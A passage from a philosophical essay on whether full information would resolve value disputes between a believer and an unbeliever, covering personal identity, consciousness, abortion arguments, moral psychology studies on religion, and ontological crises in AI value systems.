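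Bernard Williams had shown in 1970 how unstable these attitudes are. Suppose someone tells you that your mind and another person's will swap bodies, and that one of the bodies will then be tortured. You may hope the tortured body is your old one. Now suppose you are told only that you will be tortured tomorrow, after losing your memories and gaining someone else's. Most people would still be afraid, although the same thing happens to their body in both stories. An idealized person might end up caring about different things depending on which story they heard first, which is the problem Railton wanted to rule out.

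### If there are souls

Parfit thought that the idea of a soul was meaningful and that souls could exist. He imagined a Japanese woman who seems to remember being a Celtic warrior in the Bronze Age, and who can tell archaeologists where the warrior buried a bracelet. If they found it there, and there were many similar cases, we might have reason to believe that something carries memories from one life to another. Parfit thought we had no good evidence of this kind.

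But a soul need not carry memories. If God gives each person a soul that has no detectable effect on the brain, the replica on Mars will say "I'm the same person" whether or not he has the traveller's soul, so his saying it is no evidence either way (it has a likelihood ratio of 1). There would then be a fact about whether the traveller survived, but nobody could discover it by observing only the two machines. Full information would include that fact on the truth reading, but might not on the evidence reading.

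So the two people in our example could hesitate in front of the scanner for different reasons. The unbeliever might know everything that will happen but be unsure whether to count it as survival. The believer might think there is a definite fact about where her soul will go, but that she has no way to discover it.

The same difference affects mind uploading, which would mean scanning a brain and running a detailed simulation of it on a computer. On Parfit's view, a terminally ill person who knew exactly how the simulation was related to her brain would still have to decide whether that relation was as good as survival. She would also want to know whether the simulation was conscious, which is a separate question. Someone who believes in souls would want to know whether her soul had moved to the simulation. Neither person could learn about consciousness or the soul by asking the simulation,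 because it would have been built to answer as she would.

Philosophers don't agree about these cases either. In the 2020 PhilPapers Survey, 43.7% accepted or leaned towards a psychological view of personal identity, 19.1% towards a biological view and 14.9% towards a further fact. For a teleporter that uses new matter, 35.2% said the traveller survives and 40.1% said the traveller dies. For uploading, 27.5% chose survival and 54.2% chose death. These cases stipulate all the relevant physical facts, so differences in what respondents knew about the machine can't explain their disagreement.

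Questions about personal identity already matter in hospitals. Suppose a man signs a request to die if he develops advanced dementia. Ten years later he has the disease, but he is contented and doesn't remember signing the request. Someone who thinks he has had one soul all his life will say he is the person who signed. Parfit thought psychological connections come in degrees. If Parfit is right, the man's doctors could know everything about his brain and still have to decide how much authority his earlier self has over him.

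### Mary's room

Consciousness seems to be the opposite case. Most people think that there is a definite fact about whether a lobster feels pain in boiling water, and that we don't know it. But even a complete physical description of the lobster might not include that fact.

Frank Jackson made the best-known argument that some facts about conscious experience are not physical facts in *Epiphenomenal Qualia* (1982). Jackson imagines Mary, who has spent her life in a black-and-white room and has learned every physical fact about colour and colour vision from books and a black-and-white television. Then she goes out and sees a ripe tomato. Jackson thought it obvious that she learns what it is like to see red. If she already knew every physical fact, what she learns is not a physical fact.

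Many physicalists, who think everything is physical, agree that Mary gains something but deny that it is a new fact. David Lewis thought she gains abilities, such as imagining and recognizing red. Others think she comes to know an old fact in a new way, like someone who knew all about Mark Twain and then discovered that he was Samuel Clemens. Daniel Dennett denied that she would learn anything, arguing that we have no idea what someone who knew every physical fact could work out. Jackson later gave up his conclusion and became a physicalist.

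For an idealization, it doesn't matter much which of these replies is right, because all of them except Dennett's allow that a person could read every true physical description and still lack something that bears on what she wants. Railton required his adviser's knowledge to be vivid as well as complete. To inform someone fully about pain, an AI might have to make her feel it. It could perhaps give her human experiences in this way, but it could hardly let her feel what a lobster feels and then have her compare that with a human life.

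### What an ideal reasoner would need to start from

David Chalmers takes up the more general question in *Constructing the World* (2012). He asks how few truths we could give to a perfect reasoner and still enable her to work out all the others. His answer has four parts:

1. all the physical truths
2. all the truths about what conscious experiences are like
3. a statement that there is nothing else beyond what these truths require
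4. the reasoner's own place in the world, including who she is and what time it is.

Chalmers argues that, given all this, she could know every other truth just by thinking. For example, she could work out that water is H₂O from the behaviour of molecules and the experiences of people who drink it.

If he is right, information can answer every factual question. But the thesis doesn't tell us how to obtain the information on the list. The third item, that there is nothing else, also matters a great deal in disagreements about religion. If there is a God who is neither physical nor a human experience, that item is false, and we would have to add truths about God. Whoever writes the list must therefore already know whether God exists, which is the same problem the truth reading had.

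Chalmers lists experiences separately because he thinks nobody could deduce them from physics. He asks us to imagine a zombie, a creature physically identical to a person but with no experiences. If we can imagine one without contradiction, the physical facts do not logically imply that anyone is conscious.

Only 16.4% of the philosophers in the 2020 survey thought zombies were inconceivable. The largest group, 36.5%, thought they were conceivable but impossible, and 24.4% thought they were possible. Many in the largest group are physicalists. They think consciousness is nothing over and above the brain, but they would not expect a perfect reasoner to deduce it from a description of the brain. So even if physicalism is true, an AI with complete physical information might not be able to deduce which creatures are conscious.

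### If consciousness is an illusion

Illusionists think this puzzle rests on a mistake. According to Keith Frankish, who gave the view its name in 2016, our brains represent some of their own states as having a special inner quality that physics leaves out, and nothing actually has this quality. He therefore thinks we should explain why people are so convinced that their brain states have it. Illusionists accept that people see tomatoes and suffer from toothache, but they think there is nothing more to toothache than the brain's reactions, including the distress and the urge to make it stop.

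If illusionism is true, a complete account of the lobster's nervous system leaves nothing out. But people who knew all of it could still disagree, as they could about Parfit's scanner. The lobster may guard an injured claw and learn to avoid the place where it was hurt, while having no thoughts about its own suffering. One person might think the guarding and learning are enough to make boiling it alive wrong, and another might care only about animals that can reflect on their pain.

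Most philosophers reject this solution. In the survey, 62.4% said there is a hard problem of consciousness, a special difficulty in explaining why physical processes produce experience, and 29.7% said there isn't. The most popular theory, with 33.0%, was functionalism, the view that consciousness depends on what a system does and not on what it is made of. Dualism had 22.0%, the view that conscious states are brain states had 13.3%, panpsychism had 7.5%, and eliminativism, the closest to illusionism, had 4.5%.

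In the survey, 88.6% of respondents also said that some cats are conscious, 65.3% said so of fish, 34.5% of flies and 24.2% of worms. Biologists could still learn a lot about flies that would change these numbers. But to infer a fly's experiences from its brain, we need a theory that connects the two, and we can test such theories directly only on creatures that tell us what they experience.

For AI systems, even this evidence is doubtful. Only 3.4% of the philosophers thought some AI systems of 2020 were conscious, but 39.2% thought some future ones would be. A chatbot trained on human writing would probably describe feelings fluently whether or not it had any. We can examine every number inside it, which we can't do with a lobster, but a functionalist and someone who thinks consciousness requires a living brain will still disagree about how to interpret those numbers.

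An AI that extrapolated people's wishes would face this problem before it had any results. It might have to model the believer in great detail to predict what she would conclude after fifty years of study and prayer. Some functionalists would then worry that the model was a conscious person who had lived through those years and would die when the calculation ended, while the believer might worry about whether the model had a soul.

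## How far do value disputes depend on religious and metaphysical beliefs?

Information that settled whether God exists or who has a soul would end disputes about values only if people's values depended on their beliefs about these questions. Many philosophers think they often do. The American philosopher David Brink defends the view that moral questions have true answers, so he needed to explain why thoughtful people still disagree about them. Part of his explanation, in *Moral Realism and the Foundations of Ethics* (1989), is that much moral disagreement comes from disagreement about non-moral matters, including religion. For example, two people who both want to help the poor might disagree about the minimum wage because only one of them thinks it destroys jobs.

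One reply is that tracing a moral dispute to a religious one only moves it to a question that is at least as hard to settle. Economists can study what happened to jobs where the minimum wage rose, but philosophers of religion know the arguments about God very well and still disagree. This does little to weaken Brink's position, because moral questions could have true answers even if people never agreed about religion. It matters more for a full-information idealization. If people would agree on a moral question only after agreeing about God, an AI can act on that agreement only if full information would lead them to agree about God.

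Brink also assumes that the moral dispute would end if the religious one did. Abortion is a good test of this, since people on both sides often say they disagree about when a human being acquires a soul or becomes a person.

### Abortion and the soul

The Catholic Church's condemnation of abortion depends less than one might expect on when an embryo receives its soul. The Congregation for the Doctrine of the Faith (the Vatican office responsible for doctrine) left that question open in a note to its *Declaration on Procured Abortion* (1974). Some Catholic authors think the soul arrives at the first instant of life, and others think it cannot arrive before the embryo implants in the womb. In the Middle Ages, most people thought the soul arrived after the first few weeks, and some respected authors judged abortions before then more leniently. But according to the Congregation, nobody denied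 that even these were gravely wrong.

The Congregation's note gives two reasons why it does not matter when the soul arrives. First, even if the soul arrives late, the embryo is still a human life that is preparing for a soul and calls for one. Second, if the soul is probably there already, anyone who ends the embryo's life accepts the risk of killing someone who has a soul. The Congregation adds that nobody can ever prove the soul is absent.

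Full information would affect these reasons differently. The argument about risk applies only to people who don't know when the soul arrives. On the truth reading, an idealized Catholic might learn that it arrives on the twentieth day, and so know that an abortion on the tenth day kills nobody with a soul. She would then have to rely on the claim that the embryo is preparing for one. On the evidence reading, if the Congregation is right about what people can prove, she would never learn when the soul arrives, so the argument about risk would still apply whatever scientists discovered.

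Learning that there are no souls at all would undermine both reasons. But the declaration also contains an argument that does not mention the soul. Fertilization begins a new human life that belongs to neither the father nor the mother, and it "would never be made human if it were not human already". The Congregation says that reason alone, without Christian faith, is enough to require respect for human life. (Its own account of what a person is soon brings in an immortal soul created by God, so it is not clear how much it thinks reason could establish without one.)

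An atheist can also oppose abortion. In *Why Abortion Is Immoral* (1989), the American philosopher Don Marquis argued that killing an adult is wrong because it takes away the victim's future, including all the experiences and projects the victim would have valued. A fetus normally has such a future too, so Marquis concluded that killing it is usually wrong for the same reason. His argument doesn't condemn ending the life of someone who faces only pain and wants to die, because that person would not lose a future she would value. Someone who accepted this argument could agree with our believer about abortion and with our unbeliever about assisted dying, without having any opinion about God.

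Judith Jarvis Thomson made a matching argument on the other side in *A Defense of Abortion* (1971). She granted, for the sake of argument, that a fetus is a person from conception. She then imagined a woman who wakes up to find that music lovers have connected her to an unconscious violinist, who will die unless he uses her kidneys for nine months. The violinist is certainly a person, but Thomson thought the woman would be entitled to disconnect herself. If she is right, even proof that every embryo has a soul would leave people arguing about what a pregnant woman owes it.

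Settling whether embryos have souls would probably change some people's minds about abortion, but people on both sides would still have arguments left, and some of those arguments also depend on metaphysics. Marquis argues that abortion is wrong because it deprives the fetus of a valuable future, which requires the fetus to be the same individual as the adult who would enjoy that future. If psychological continuity is what matters, as Parfit thought, it is doubtful that an early fetus loses anything when it dies, because it has no thoughts or memories to connect it to that adult. People who knew every fact about fetal development could still disagree about whether psychological continuity is what matters.

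### The widow who eats fish

Psychologists have had a similar argument about differences between cultures. It grew out of experiments by Elliot Turiel and his collaborators in the 1970s, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Moral/Conventional Distinction*. Young children typically think that hitting another child would be wrong even in a country where adults allowed it, but that whether a child can wear pyjamas to school depends on the local rules. Turiel defined morality in terms of harm, injustice and the violation of rights, and treated other rules as conventions.

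In 1987, the anthropologist Richard Shweder and two colleagues, Manamohan Mahapatra and Joan Miller, published a study that challenged this account. They asked adults and children in Bhubaneswar, a Hindu temple town in eastern India, and in Hyde Park, a university neighbourhood in Chicago, about food, clothing and the roles of men and women, as well as about harm and injustice. One question was about a widow eating fish, which the customs of Bhubaneswar forbid. *Affect, Culture, and Morality, or Is It Wrong to Eat Your Dog?* (Haidt, Koller and Dias, 1993) reports that both Brahmins and low-caste Indians treated such practices as moral obligations that hold everywhere, while the Americans thought that some of them were only conventions.

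Turiel, Melanie Killen and Charles Helwig replied in the same year that the two groups were judging different acts. In Bhubaneswar, people believe that fish stimulates a woman's sexual appetite and that a widow who eats it will act on her urges and offend her dead husband's spirit. Americans who regard the rule as an arbitrary restriction on diet don't share these beliefs, so they see no harm in breaking it. Both groups would presumably agree that it is wrong to insult one's husband or wife.

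On this interpretation, the disagreement about the widow depends on factual beliefs, as Brink would expect. One is that the dead husband survives as a spirit, which is no easier to test than the existence of God. But the argument against eating fish also depends on fish having the effect people think it has, and a nutritionist could test that. If it has no such effect, a widow could eat fish without offending anyone, whether or not there are spirits. When a moral conclusion also depends on a more ordinary factual belief, information may sometimes settle the dispute without settling the metaphysical question behind it.

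Shared beliefs might not be enough for agreement. An American who became convinced that a dead husband's spirit was watching his widow might still think that his feelings should not control what she eats or whom she sleeps with, and a widow in Bhubaneswar might agree. In *Moral Development in Culture*, Wainryb criticizes Shweder and other cultural psychologists for treating each culture as if it had a single point of view. She argues that people with more and less power often have different experiences and interests, and that some of them dislike or resist the customs they live under. If widows and their brothers-in-law share all the relevant beliefs about fish and spirits but still disagree about the rule, those beliefs don't explain their disagreement.

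In an earlier study (1991), Wainryb tested the role of factual beliefs more directly by varying the assumptions behind a moral judgment. For example, people can consider whether a father may spank his son, first assuming that spanking helps children to learn and then assuming that it doesn't. People's judgments of an act tended to change with the assumptions, which supported Turiel's side. But people can fairly easily imagine being wrong about spanking. A devout woman who tries to imagine that there is no God would have to change so many other beliefs that her guess about what she would then think of assisted dying may be unreliable.

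Haidt and two colleagues in Brazil looked for moral judgments that did not depend on beliefs about harm. They wrote stories about offensive but harmless private acts, such as cleaning one's toilet with a flag. They presented these to 360 adults and children from richer and poorer groups in Philadelphia and in Porto Alegre and Recife, Brazil. To find out whether people saw the acts as moral violations, they asked whether someone should stop or punish the person and whether the act would be wrong everywhere.

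College students at elite universities treated the acts as breaches of convention or matters of personal preference. Most other participants, especially in Brazil, thought the acts were morally wrong. In this larger group, emotional reactions predicted judgments better than opinions about whether the act did harm. Participants might have seen harm in a story that the researchers intended to be harmless. But if beliefs about hidden harm explained the judgments, as they may in the case of the widow, we would expect opinions about harm to predict them better than feelings do.

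Haidt and colleagues connect these results with Shweder's later idea of an "ethics of divinity", in which a person is a spiritual being who should stay pure and avoid degrading acts. Hindu rules about pollution and the food laws of the Old Testament are examples of this ethic. Someone might keep such rules because she believes pollution damages her soul, in which case her wish to avoid it is a derived value. Or purity may matter to her for its own sake, as a basic value. Correcting her beliefs about the soul would undermine the rules only in the first case. We can't tell which case applies just by asking whether she thinks an act is wrong.

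### Could God make stealing right?

Some believers hold that acts are right or wrong only because God commands or forbids them, a view philosophers call divine command theory. If believers generally thought this way, their whole morality would depend on their belief in God, and losing that belief would leave them with no reason to think even theft or cruelty was wrong.

In one of the two studies in *God's Word, Religious Rules*, Nucci and Turiel (1993) asked 64 Amish-Mennonite children aged 10 to 16 about four moral rules and seven other rules of their religion. They asked whether anyone could change the rules, whether the rules applied to people outside the religion, and whether the rules depended on God's word. They also asked Christian and Jewish children whether stealing would be right if God commanded it, and most thought it would still be wrong. *The relationship between religious rules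 and the moral judgments*, a 2007 dissertation on Turkish Muslims, summarizes the finding cautiously, saying that conservative Christians and Jews judge moral issues by justice, rights and human welfare, and do not rely *solely* on religious precepts.

Later studies found something similar. In *The Role of Religion in the Domain Theory of Moral Development* (1997), most of 51 Orthodox Jewish adolescents thought that typical moral rules applied to everyone and did not depend on God's word. In *Children deny that God could change morality*, Reinecke and Solomon asked 129 American children whether God could change moral claims that nearly everyone accepts (such as that it's not okay to call someone a mean name), more controversial moral claims (such as that it's not okay to tell a small lie to make someone happy), and physical facts (such as that fire is hotter than snow). The children tended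 to think that God's power to change morality was limited, although those aged four to six did not distinguish between these kinds of claim.

We could have expected religious teaching to have the opposite effect. Reinecke and Solomon point out that children who learn more about religion may come to accept that God is all-powerful and the source of morality. A child who had learned this thoroughly might say that God could make anything right.

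These answers don't show that the children's morality would survive without God. A child who believes that God is perfectly good may reject the idea of God commanding theft because she is sure he never would. Her answer would then reflect her beliefs about God's character, not what she would think if there were no God. Religious and secular people also share rules against hitting and stealing, while the disputes considered here are mostly about matters like assisted dying, on which religious teachings and secular opinion often differ.

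The believer can agree with these children about stealing and still have a view of assisted dying that depends on God. She and the unbeliever both accept the ordinary rule against taking what belongs to someone else, and she applies it to a life that she thinks belongs to God. So she doesn't need to think that God decides what is right.

### When values shape beliefs about God

This description of the believer assumes that she opposes assisted dying for the reason she gives, that life belongs to God. But people are sometimes wrong about their own reasons. Abelson (1986) describes a survey in which Phoebe Ellsworth and Lee Ross asked strong supporters of the death penalty whether they had one fundamental reason for their view. The vast majority said they did, and that it was deterrence. The researchers then asked them to suppose they had seen completely clear evidence that executions do not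 deter crime. Over 90% said they would still support the death penalty.

In Abelson's view, this implies that the arguments people give for strong beliefs may be rationalizations. Some respondents may have had other good reasons that they had not mentioned, such as a belief that murderers deserve to die. Either way, if their second answer was accurate, evidence about deterrence would have changed far fewer minds than one would expect from their first answer. The believer might similarly oppose assisted dying mainly because the idea of killing a patient horrifies her, and have adopted the argument about God's ownership of life because it supports what she already felt.

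People's opinions may influence what they think God wants. The ancient Greek philosopher Xenophanes made a related point about appearance, in a passage quoted in *The faces of God in America*, when he said that if horses could draw, they would draw their gods as horses. Epley, Converse and colleagues (2009), in *Believers' estimates of God's beliefs are more egocentric*, looked for the same tendency in opinions about ethics and politics. In four surveys, believers gave their own views on various issues and estimated the views of God and of other people, including, according to UChicago News (2009), Bill Gates, George W. Bush and the average American. Believers' own views matched the ones they ascribed to God more closely than the ones they ascribed to anybody else.

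We should expect this even if believers are reasonable. Someone who thinks the death penalty is wrong, and that God is never mistaken about right and wrong, has to conclude that God opposes it too, whereas she can easily suppose that Bill Gates is mistaken. The correlation also can't show which view came first, since it would be the same if people had started with a firm idea of what God thinks and adopted it.

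Two further studies were experiments, so they are better evidence of causation. In one, participants wrote a speech for or against the death penalty and delivered it in front of a video camera, an exercise that tends to move people's opinions towards the side they argue for. Epley and colleagues found that changing people's own views changed their estimates of God's views in a similar way. It did not change their estimates of other people's views as consistently. So a believer's opinion can influence what she thinks God wants. (A brain-imaging study also found that thinking about God's views activated many of the same regions as thinking about one's own, but this overlap does not tell us which view influences the other.)

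The experiments do not show that most religious values begin this way. A speech may briefly shift someone's opinion, but a believer may have learned her church's teaching on killing before she had any opinion of her own. The experiments also do not rule out influence in the other direction. The researchers acknowledged that people may still rely on what they presume God thinks when they are unsure of their own views. To measure that influence, an experiment would have to change what people think God wants and see whether their own opinions changed too.

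In *How Christians Reconcile Their Personal Political Views*, Ross, Lelkes and Russell (2012) compared people who share a religion but disagree about politics. They recruited American Christians through an online survey panel and asked them to rate their own political views and the views Jesus would hold if he were alive today, from 1 (extremely liberal) to 100 (extremely conservative). They excluded people who placed themselves exactly in the middle, which left 213 liberals and 261 conservatives.

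| Average rating | Liberals | Conservatives | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Own views | 20.75 | 77.09 | 56.34 |
| Jesus's views | 26.98 | 72.82 | 45.84 |

The liberals and conservatives differed almost as much in the political views they attributed to Jesus as in their own. They also differed on which of his teachings mattered most. About half the liberals and two-thirds of the conservatives thought that his teachings on personal morality and on caring for the less fortunate were equally important. The other liberals chose caring for the less fortunate over personal morality by more than four to one. The other conservatives leaned towards personal morality, though less strongly.

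But both liberals and conservatives thought Jesus would disagree with them on some issues. Liberals thought he would be more conservative than they were on abortion and gay marriage, and conservatives thought he would be more liberal than they were on taxing the rich and on the treatment of illegal immigrants. Something other than their politics, such as what they had read in the Bible or heard in church, must have influenced their picture of him. On the issues where they felt closest to Jesus, both groups thought he would go further than they did. Liberals thought he would be even more generous to the poor, and conservatives thought he would be even stricter about marriage.

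Ross and colleagues suspect that Christians adjust their idea of Jesus to reduce the conflict between their politics and their faith, but they say their data cannot establish this. Some people may instead have become liberals because they took Jesus's teaching about the poor most seriously, or conservatives because they cared most about his moral teaching. Others might have got both their politics and their picture of Jesus from family and church. An experiment could make people more aware of a conflict between their politics and scripture, and measure whether they then saw Jesus's views as closer to their own. Ross and colleagues point out that this still would not show how much of the existing difference between liberals' and conservatives' pictures of Jesus arose that way.

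These Christians disagree about taxes, immigration, abortion and marriage despite sharing a religion. An unbeliever who became convinced God exists would still have to work out what God wants, and could end up on either side of most political disputes. On the truth reading, fully informed Christians would also know what Jesus would think about each issue, and at least one side would learn it had been wrong about him. Those who had been wrong might then change their politics to match his, but many Christians in the survey already thought they disagreed with him about something.

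## What happens to a person's values when the belief beneath them is corrected?

Suppose the believer really opposes assisted dying because she thinks life belongs to God, and she learns there is no God. We might expect her opposition to disappear, as Lonnie's craving for milk would if he learned that milk would make him worse. But Lonnie would still want to feel better, and clear liquids would help. The believer's basic value was respect for what belongs to God, and if there is no God, that value no longer applies to anything.

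### Goals that refer to things that don't exist

AI researchers have studied a similar problem in machines. De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, considers an agent with an ontology (a model of what the world contains) and a utility function (a score for how good each possible state of that world is). If the agent adopts a better ontology, its utility function may refer to things that the new ontology does not contain. De Blanc calls this an ontological crisis. For example, a machine that uses classical physics might aim to keep a region at a certain temperature, defined by the movement of atoms. If the machine switches to quantum physics, atoms are no longer clearly defined objects, and its new model may not include them at all.

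A programmer could avoid the problem by defining the goal in terms of the agent's sensor readings, since these do not depend on the ontology. De Blanc finds this unsatisfactory because we build such agents to change the world, not to produce certain readings. The believer could make the same objection, because she wants to respect God, not just to feel that she is doing so.

De Blanc's own method translates the old goal into the new model. U scores the states of the old model, and φ matches each state of the new model with the old state or states it most resembles, so a new state s gets the score U(φ(s)). He chooses φ so that each model can simulate the other as closely as possible, both in how actions change the world and in what the agent observes. In his example, an agent wants to stand at the right-hand end of a corridor that it believes has four positions, then discovers that there are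 five. φ matches the new right-hand end with the old one, so the agent still goes to the right-hand end. It matches the new middle position about equally with the two old middle positions.

De Blanc calls this method ad hoc, and it is impractical for large models. It works in the corridor because the right-hand end still exists in the new model, but it would give a strange result for the believer, whose new model has no God. In her old model, a doctor who ends a patient's life takes something that belongs to God. Her new model contains the same doctor, patient and death. If the two models predict the same observations, as Hick thought they might for events in this life, the closest match for an assisted death in the new model is an assisted death in the old one. She would therefore give it the same low score and go on opposing assisted dying as if God still owned the patient's life.

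The computer engineer Wei Dai (2012), in *Ontological Crisis in Humans*, argues that people face the same problem. He imagines a robot that collects loose change around the house and thinks of the world as everyday objects. A prankster replaces its model with one based on particle physics, and the robot crashes because its goals refer to coins and the new model contains only particles. Human values refer to ourselves, other people and how much pain someone is in, and physics has no basic category for any of these. Wei Dai thinks we cope by keeping our everyday model and consulting physics only when we need it. He also suggests there may be no principled way to translate our values fully into the terms of physics.

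LessWrong's *Ontological Crisis* gives losing faith as a clear example of such a crisis, but Wei Dai doubts that it is a severe one, because a world of people and objects is not very different from a world of people, objects and gods. He seems right that the believer would still know what patients and pain are. But a comment on his post raises a good objection. Suppose someone has always cared more about avoiding God's displeasure than about everything else put together. She may never have had to decide how her other concerns compare, except by asking what God would prefer. Once she stops believing in God, everything she does suddenly depends on those comparisons.

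### Rescuing a value

Yudkowsky's answer is to "rescue" the value by applying it to whatever turns out to be there. In Arbital's *Rescuing the utility function*, he imagines a species that values warmth for its own sake and then learns that heat is the disordered motion of particles. Hot water is still hot after this discovery, so the species could value that motion as it had valued warmth, rather than despair that there is "really" no such thing as heat. He thinks that when one thing turns out to consist of another, we should by default feel the same about both.

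God's case is different, because atheists do not think that God turned out to consist of something else. It is more like another of Yudkowsky's examples, in which people believe that heat is a fluid called caloric and conclude that they value the fluid. When they learn that caloric does not exist, they could look for the nearest thing to it, which might be electricity. It makes more sense for them to return to their earlier liking for warmth and start again from there.

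Yudkowsky applies this to someone who thinks goodness is whatever God wants and then learns there is no God. She could despair over God's absence, or find the closest thing to God and base her morality on that. Or she could go back to the feelings she had interpreted through her belief in God and work out what they imply in a world without God. Yudkowsky expects most people to find the last response most appealing. But he accepts that all three are consistent, since someone who had fully adopted one would not want to switch to another.

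It is not obvious how far back she should go. The Arbital article points out that Christian theology helped produce opposition to slavery, partly through the belief that God created all souls equal. Someone who went back to the feelings she had before she learned any theology might lose her commitment to human equality along with her belief in souls. The article considers keeping explicit moral theories unless they need a lot of stretching, or distrusting only those reached by fragile reasoning. It also suggests letting one person look at the results and reject any that are horrifying, but notes that the ancient Greeks might have been horrified by a future in which people cared little for a glorious death in battle.

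Some people may have no earlier values to return to when a belief is corrected. Yudkowsky imagines aliens born with a sense that whatever their Hive Queen commands is right. If they learn that she is not all-knowing, they cannot return to an earlier morality, because they never had one. Humans are not born believing in a particular religion, but someone raised in one from early childhood may be unable to tell which of her feelings about life and death came before it.

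### Three rules for the believer

Once the believer knew there was no God, an AI could treat her respect for God's ownership of life in at least three ways. It could drop the value and leave everything else she cares about unchanged. It could translate the value into a similar one that does not require God, such as reverence for life. Or it could keep her opposition to ending a patient's life as a basic value.

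We can apply these rules to two people who ask for help to die. One is in severe pain and has a week to live, and the other is a healthy man of 80 who is tired of life. Each verdict below is a natural result of its rule, though others are possible.

| Rule | What she now cares about | Patient with a week to live | Healthy man of 80 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Drop | Her other values, such as compassion and freedom | Allow | Allow, if his choice is free and settled |
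| Translate | Reverence for life | Perhaps allow, because so little life remains | Forbid |
| Keep | Never ending a patient's life | Forbid | Forbid |

The middle rule could also give other results, because it is unclear what most resembles God's ownership of a life. If there is no divine owner, the person living the life may have the next best claim to it. On that translation, the believer would agree with the unbeliever that people may decide for themselves when to die.

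The three versions of the believer know the same facts about God, the two people and the likely effects of a law, so more information about these would not help an AI choose which version to follow. Information about the believer herself might help, because an AI could use it to predict how she would react to losing her faith. Yudkowsky does something like this for Fred, whose wish to be free of hatred outlives his belief in celestial beings. He treats this as a fact about how Fred would develop, so another islander who lost the same false belief might also lose the wish.

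The believer may be less predictable than Fred. After losing her faith, she might come to different conclusions depending on which friends she talked to in the first few months. Yudkowsky notes that when someone is undecided about what kind of person to be, the uncertainty can affect hundreds or millions of other decisions. Even an accurate prediction would not show that her reaction was good. If the AI predicted that she would despair and stop caring about anything, few people would say she really wanted this.

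### If God exists necessarily

Many theists think that God exists necessarily, just as seven is necessarily prime. For them, "What would you want if there were no God?" is a question about an impossible situation.

Kraay, in *Invitation to the Axiology of Theism*, explains why this causes trouble. On the standard theory, from David Lewis and Robert Stalnaker, we work out what would happen if something were true by considering the possible worlds most like ours in which it is true. If there are no such worlds, every claim about what would happen counts as true. It would then be true both that the believer would accept assisted dying if there were no God and that she would oppose it. An atheist who thinks God's existence is impossible has the same difficulty when he asks what he would want if there were a God.

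Kraay describes several replies, none of which has won general agreement. The philosopher Guy Kahane points out that we already seem to make sense of such claims. When one of Dostoevsky's characters says that everything is permitted if God doesn't exist, readers find this frightening, whether or not they think God exists necessarily. T. J. Mawson suggests that God's existence could be necessary in a weaker sense, which would make a world without God logically possible. Mawson's reply doesn't help theists who think that God's existence is necessary in the strictest sense.

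Another philosopher, Mugg, compares the task to following a cartoon in which Bugs Bunny picks up a hole, throws it against a wall and jumps through. We can follow the story by setting aside our belief that nobody can pick up a hole. The believer could similarly set aside her belief in God. But before she could imagine the case, she would have to decide which of her other beliefs, including her values, to set aside with it. She would still oppose assisted dying if she kept her belief that doctors must not end their patients' lives, but she might not if she set that aside too.

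Kahane also suggests substituting a possible situation for an impossible one. A woman can reasonably think that she is better off than she would have been in the Middle Ages, even if nobody born then could have been her, because she can imagine the life of someone similar. A good substitute for a world without God is harder to find. Kraay notes that a theist might think the closest one contains a being just like God except that there is one fact it doesn't know. If that being had created human life, it might have as good a claim to own it as God does, in which case the believer's view of assisted dying would not change.

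I think Kahane's most useful suggestion is to consider what may be true for all we know. A mathematician who doesn't know whether a conjecture is true can work out what would follow either way, even though one of the alternatives is impossible. Likewise, a believer can ask what to do if there turns out to be no God. Kraay points out that someone who takes herself to know that God exists can't do this. But an AI could still ask what she would want if she came to believe there was no God, which is possible, since people do lose their faith. This avoids the logical problem, but she might reply that the answer only describes what she would want after making a terrible mistake.

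A further difficulty arises if God is the source of morality. Kraay warns that we can't imagine a world without God just by crossing God out of a description of ours. If God is the only source of value, a world without God contains nothing of value, and if nothing could exist unless God had created it, that world has no patients or doctors either. A believer who holds divine command theory might similarly say that without God nothing would be right or wrong, including assisted dying.

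She could avoid this conclusion by treating divine command theory as an explanation of what wrongness is, just as caloric theory was an explanation of what heat is. People who learned that caloric did not exist still believed that fires were hot. Similarly, if she learned that there was no God, she might decide that she had been mistaken about what makes cruelty wrong but still believe that it is wrong. Another divine command theorist might insist that wrongness could only be disobedience to God. The two could agree that there is no God and still disagree about whether anything is wrong.

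### If the unbeliever is mistaken

Now suppose the unbeliever learns that there is a God to whom every human life belongs. His support for assisted dying rested partly on the belief that a person's life belongs to nobody else, so he might drop his claim that patients have a right to choose when to die. He might instead translate it into a claim that patients can make decisions about their lives in the way that trustees can often make important decisions about property they look after for someone else. Or he might keep people's freedom as a basic value that outweighs God's claim, just as someone can accept that a landlord owns a house and still think it wrong to evict a dying tenant.

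The unbeliever also wanted to relieve suffering. Linford and Megill say in *Cognitive Bias, the Axiological Question and the Epistemic Probability of Theistic Belief* that a perfectly good and all-powerful God would not allow pointless suffering. If so, the unbeliever would have to conclude that the patient's pain served some purpose. But this would be as much a reason to withhold morphine as to forbid assisted dying, and most religious people approve of painkillers. He would need to know the purpose before he could tell whether anyone should interfere with it.

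He might also wish that he had been right. The American philosopher Thomas Nagel, an atheist, wrote, "I hope there is no God! I don't want there to be a God". Kahane suggests Nagel was thinking that, if God existed, humans would be subordinate to a moral superior who deserved their worship. We could then never have complete independence or privacy, because God would always have authority over us and know our thoughts.

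In *On Preferring that God Not Exist (or That God Exist)*, Davis (2014) presents the disagreement as a conversation between two philosophers. Jill believes in God, and William is an agnostic. They agree on what God would be like, and both think reason can neither prove nor disprove God's existence. Jill wants God to exist because God would give people a purpose and bring about justice. William doesn't want anyone to watch his thoughts or tell him how to live.

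Jill replies that a perfectly good God would never misuse what he knew, and that privacy also protects people who abuse children. William still finds the idea creepy. When he compares God's threat of punishment to a robber's, Jill says it is more like a government's threat to punish speeding, since it only forces people to do what they ought to anyway. But she concedes that for someone who values independence as much as William does, the threat is a powerful reason to prefer that God not exist.

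If William became convinced that God existed, he and Jill would share that belief but have opposite attitudes to God's existence. They could even agree on everything that would be good or bad about it. In most of their arguments for the value of God's existence, Linford and Megill conclude that it would make the world better *in at least one respect*, for example because everyone would eventually get what they deserved. William could accept this and still think that the loss of independence mattered more. More information about God would not settle how they should weigh justice against independence.

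Linford and Megill think the vast majority of theists want God to exist. Unbelievers are more divided. The philosopher Michael Tooley, for example, thinks God's existence very improbable but says it would be a very good thing. Gervais, McKay and colleagues (2025), in *Belief in belief*, studied a related attitude among 3,804 people in eight fairly secular countries, including Japan, Sweden and the United Kingdom. Participants read about someone whose action had the side effect of creating either more atheists or more believers, and judged whether the person had done this intentionally. People tend to call a side effect intentional when they think it is bad. Even atheists were more likely to call the side effect intentional when it was creating more atheists.

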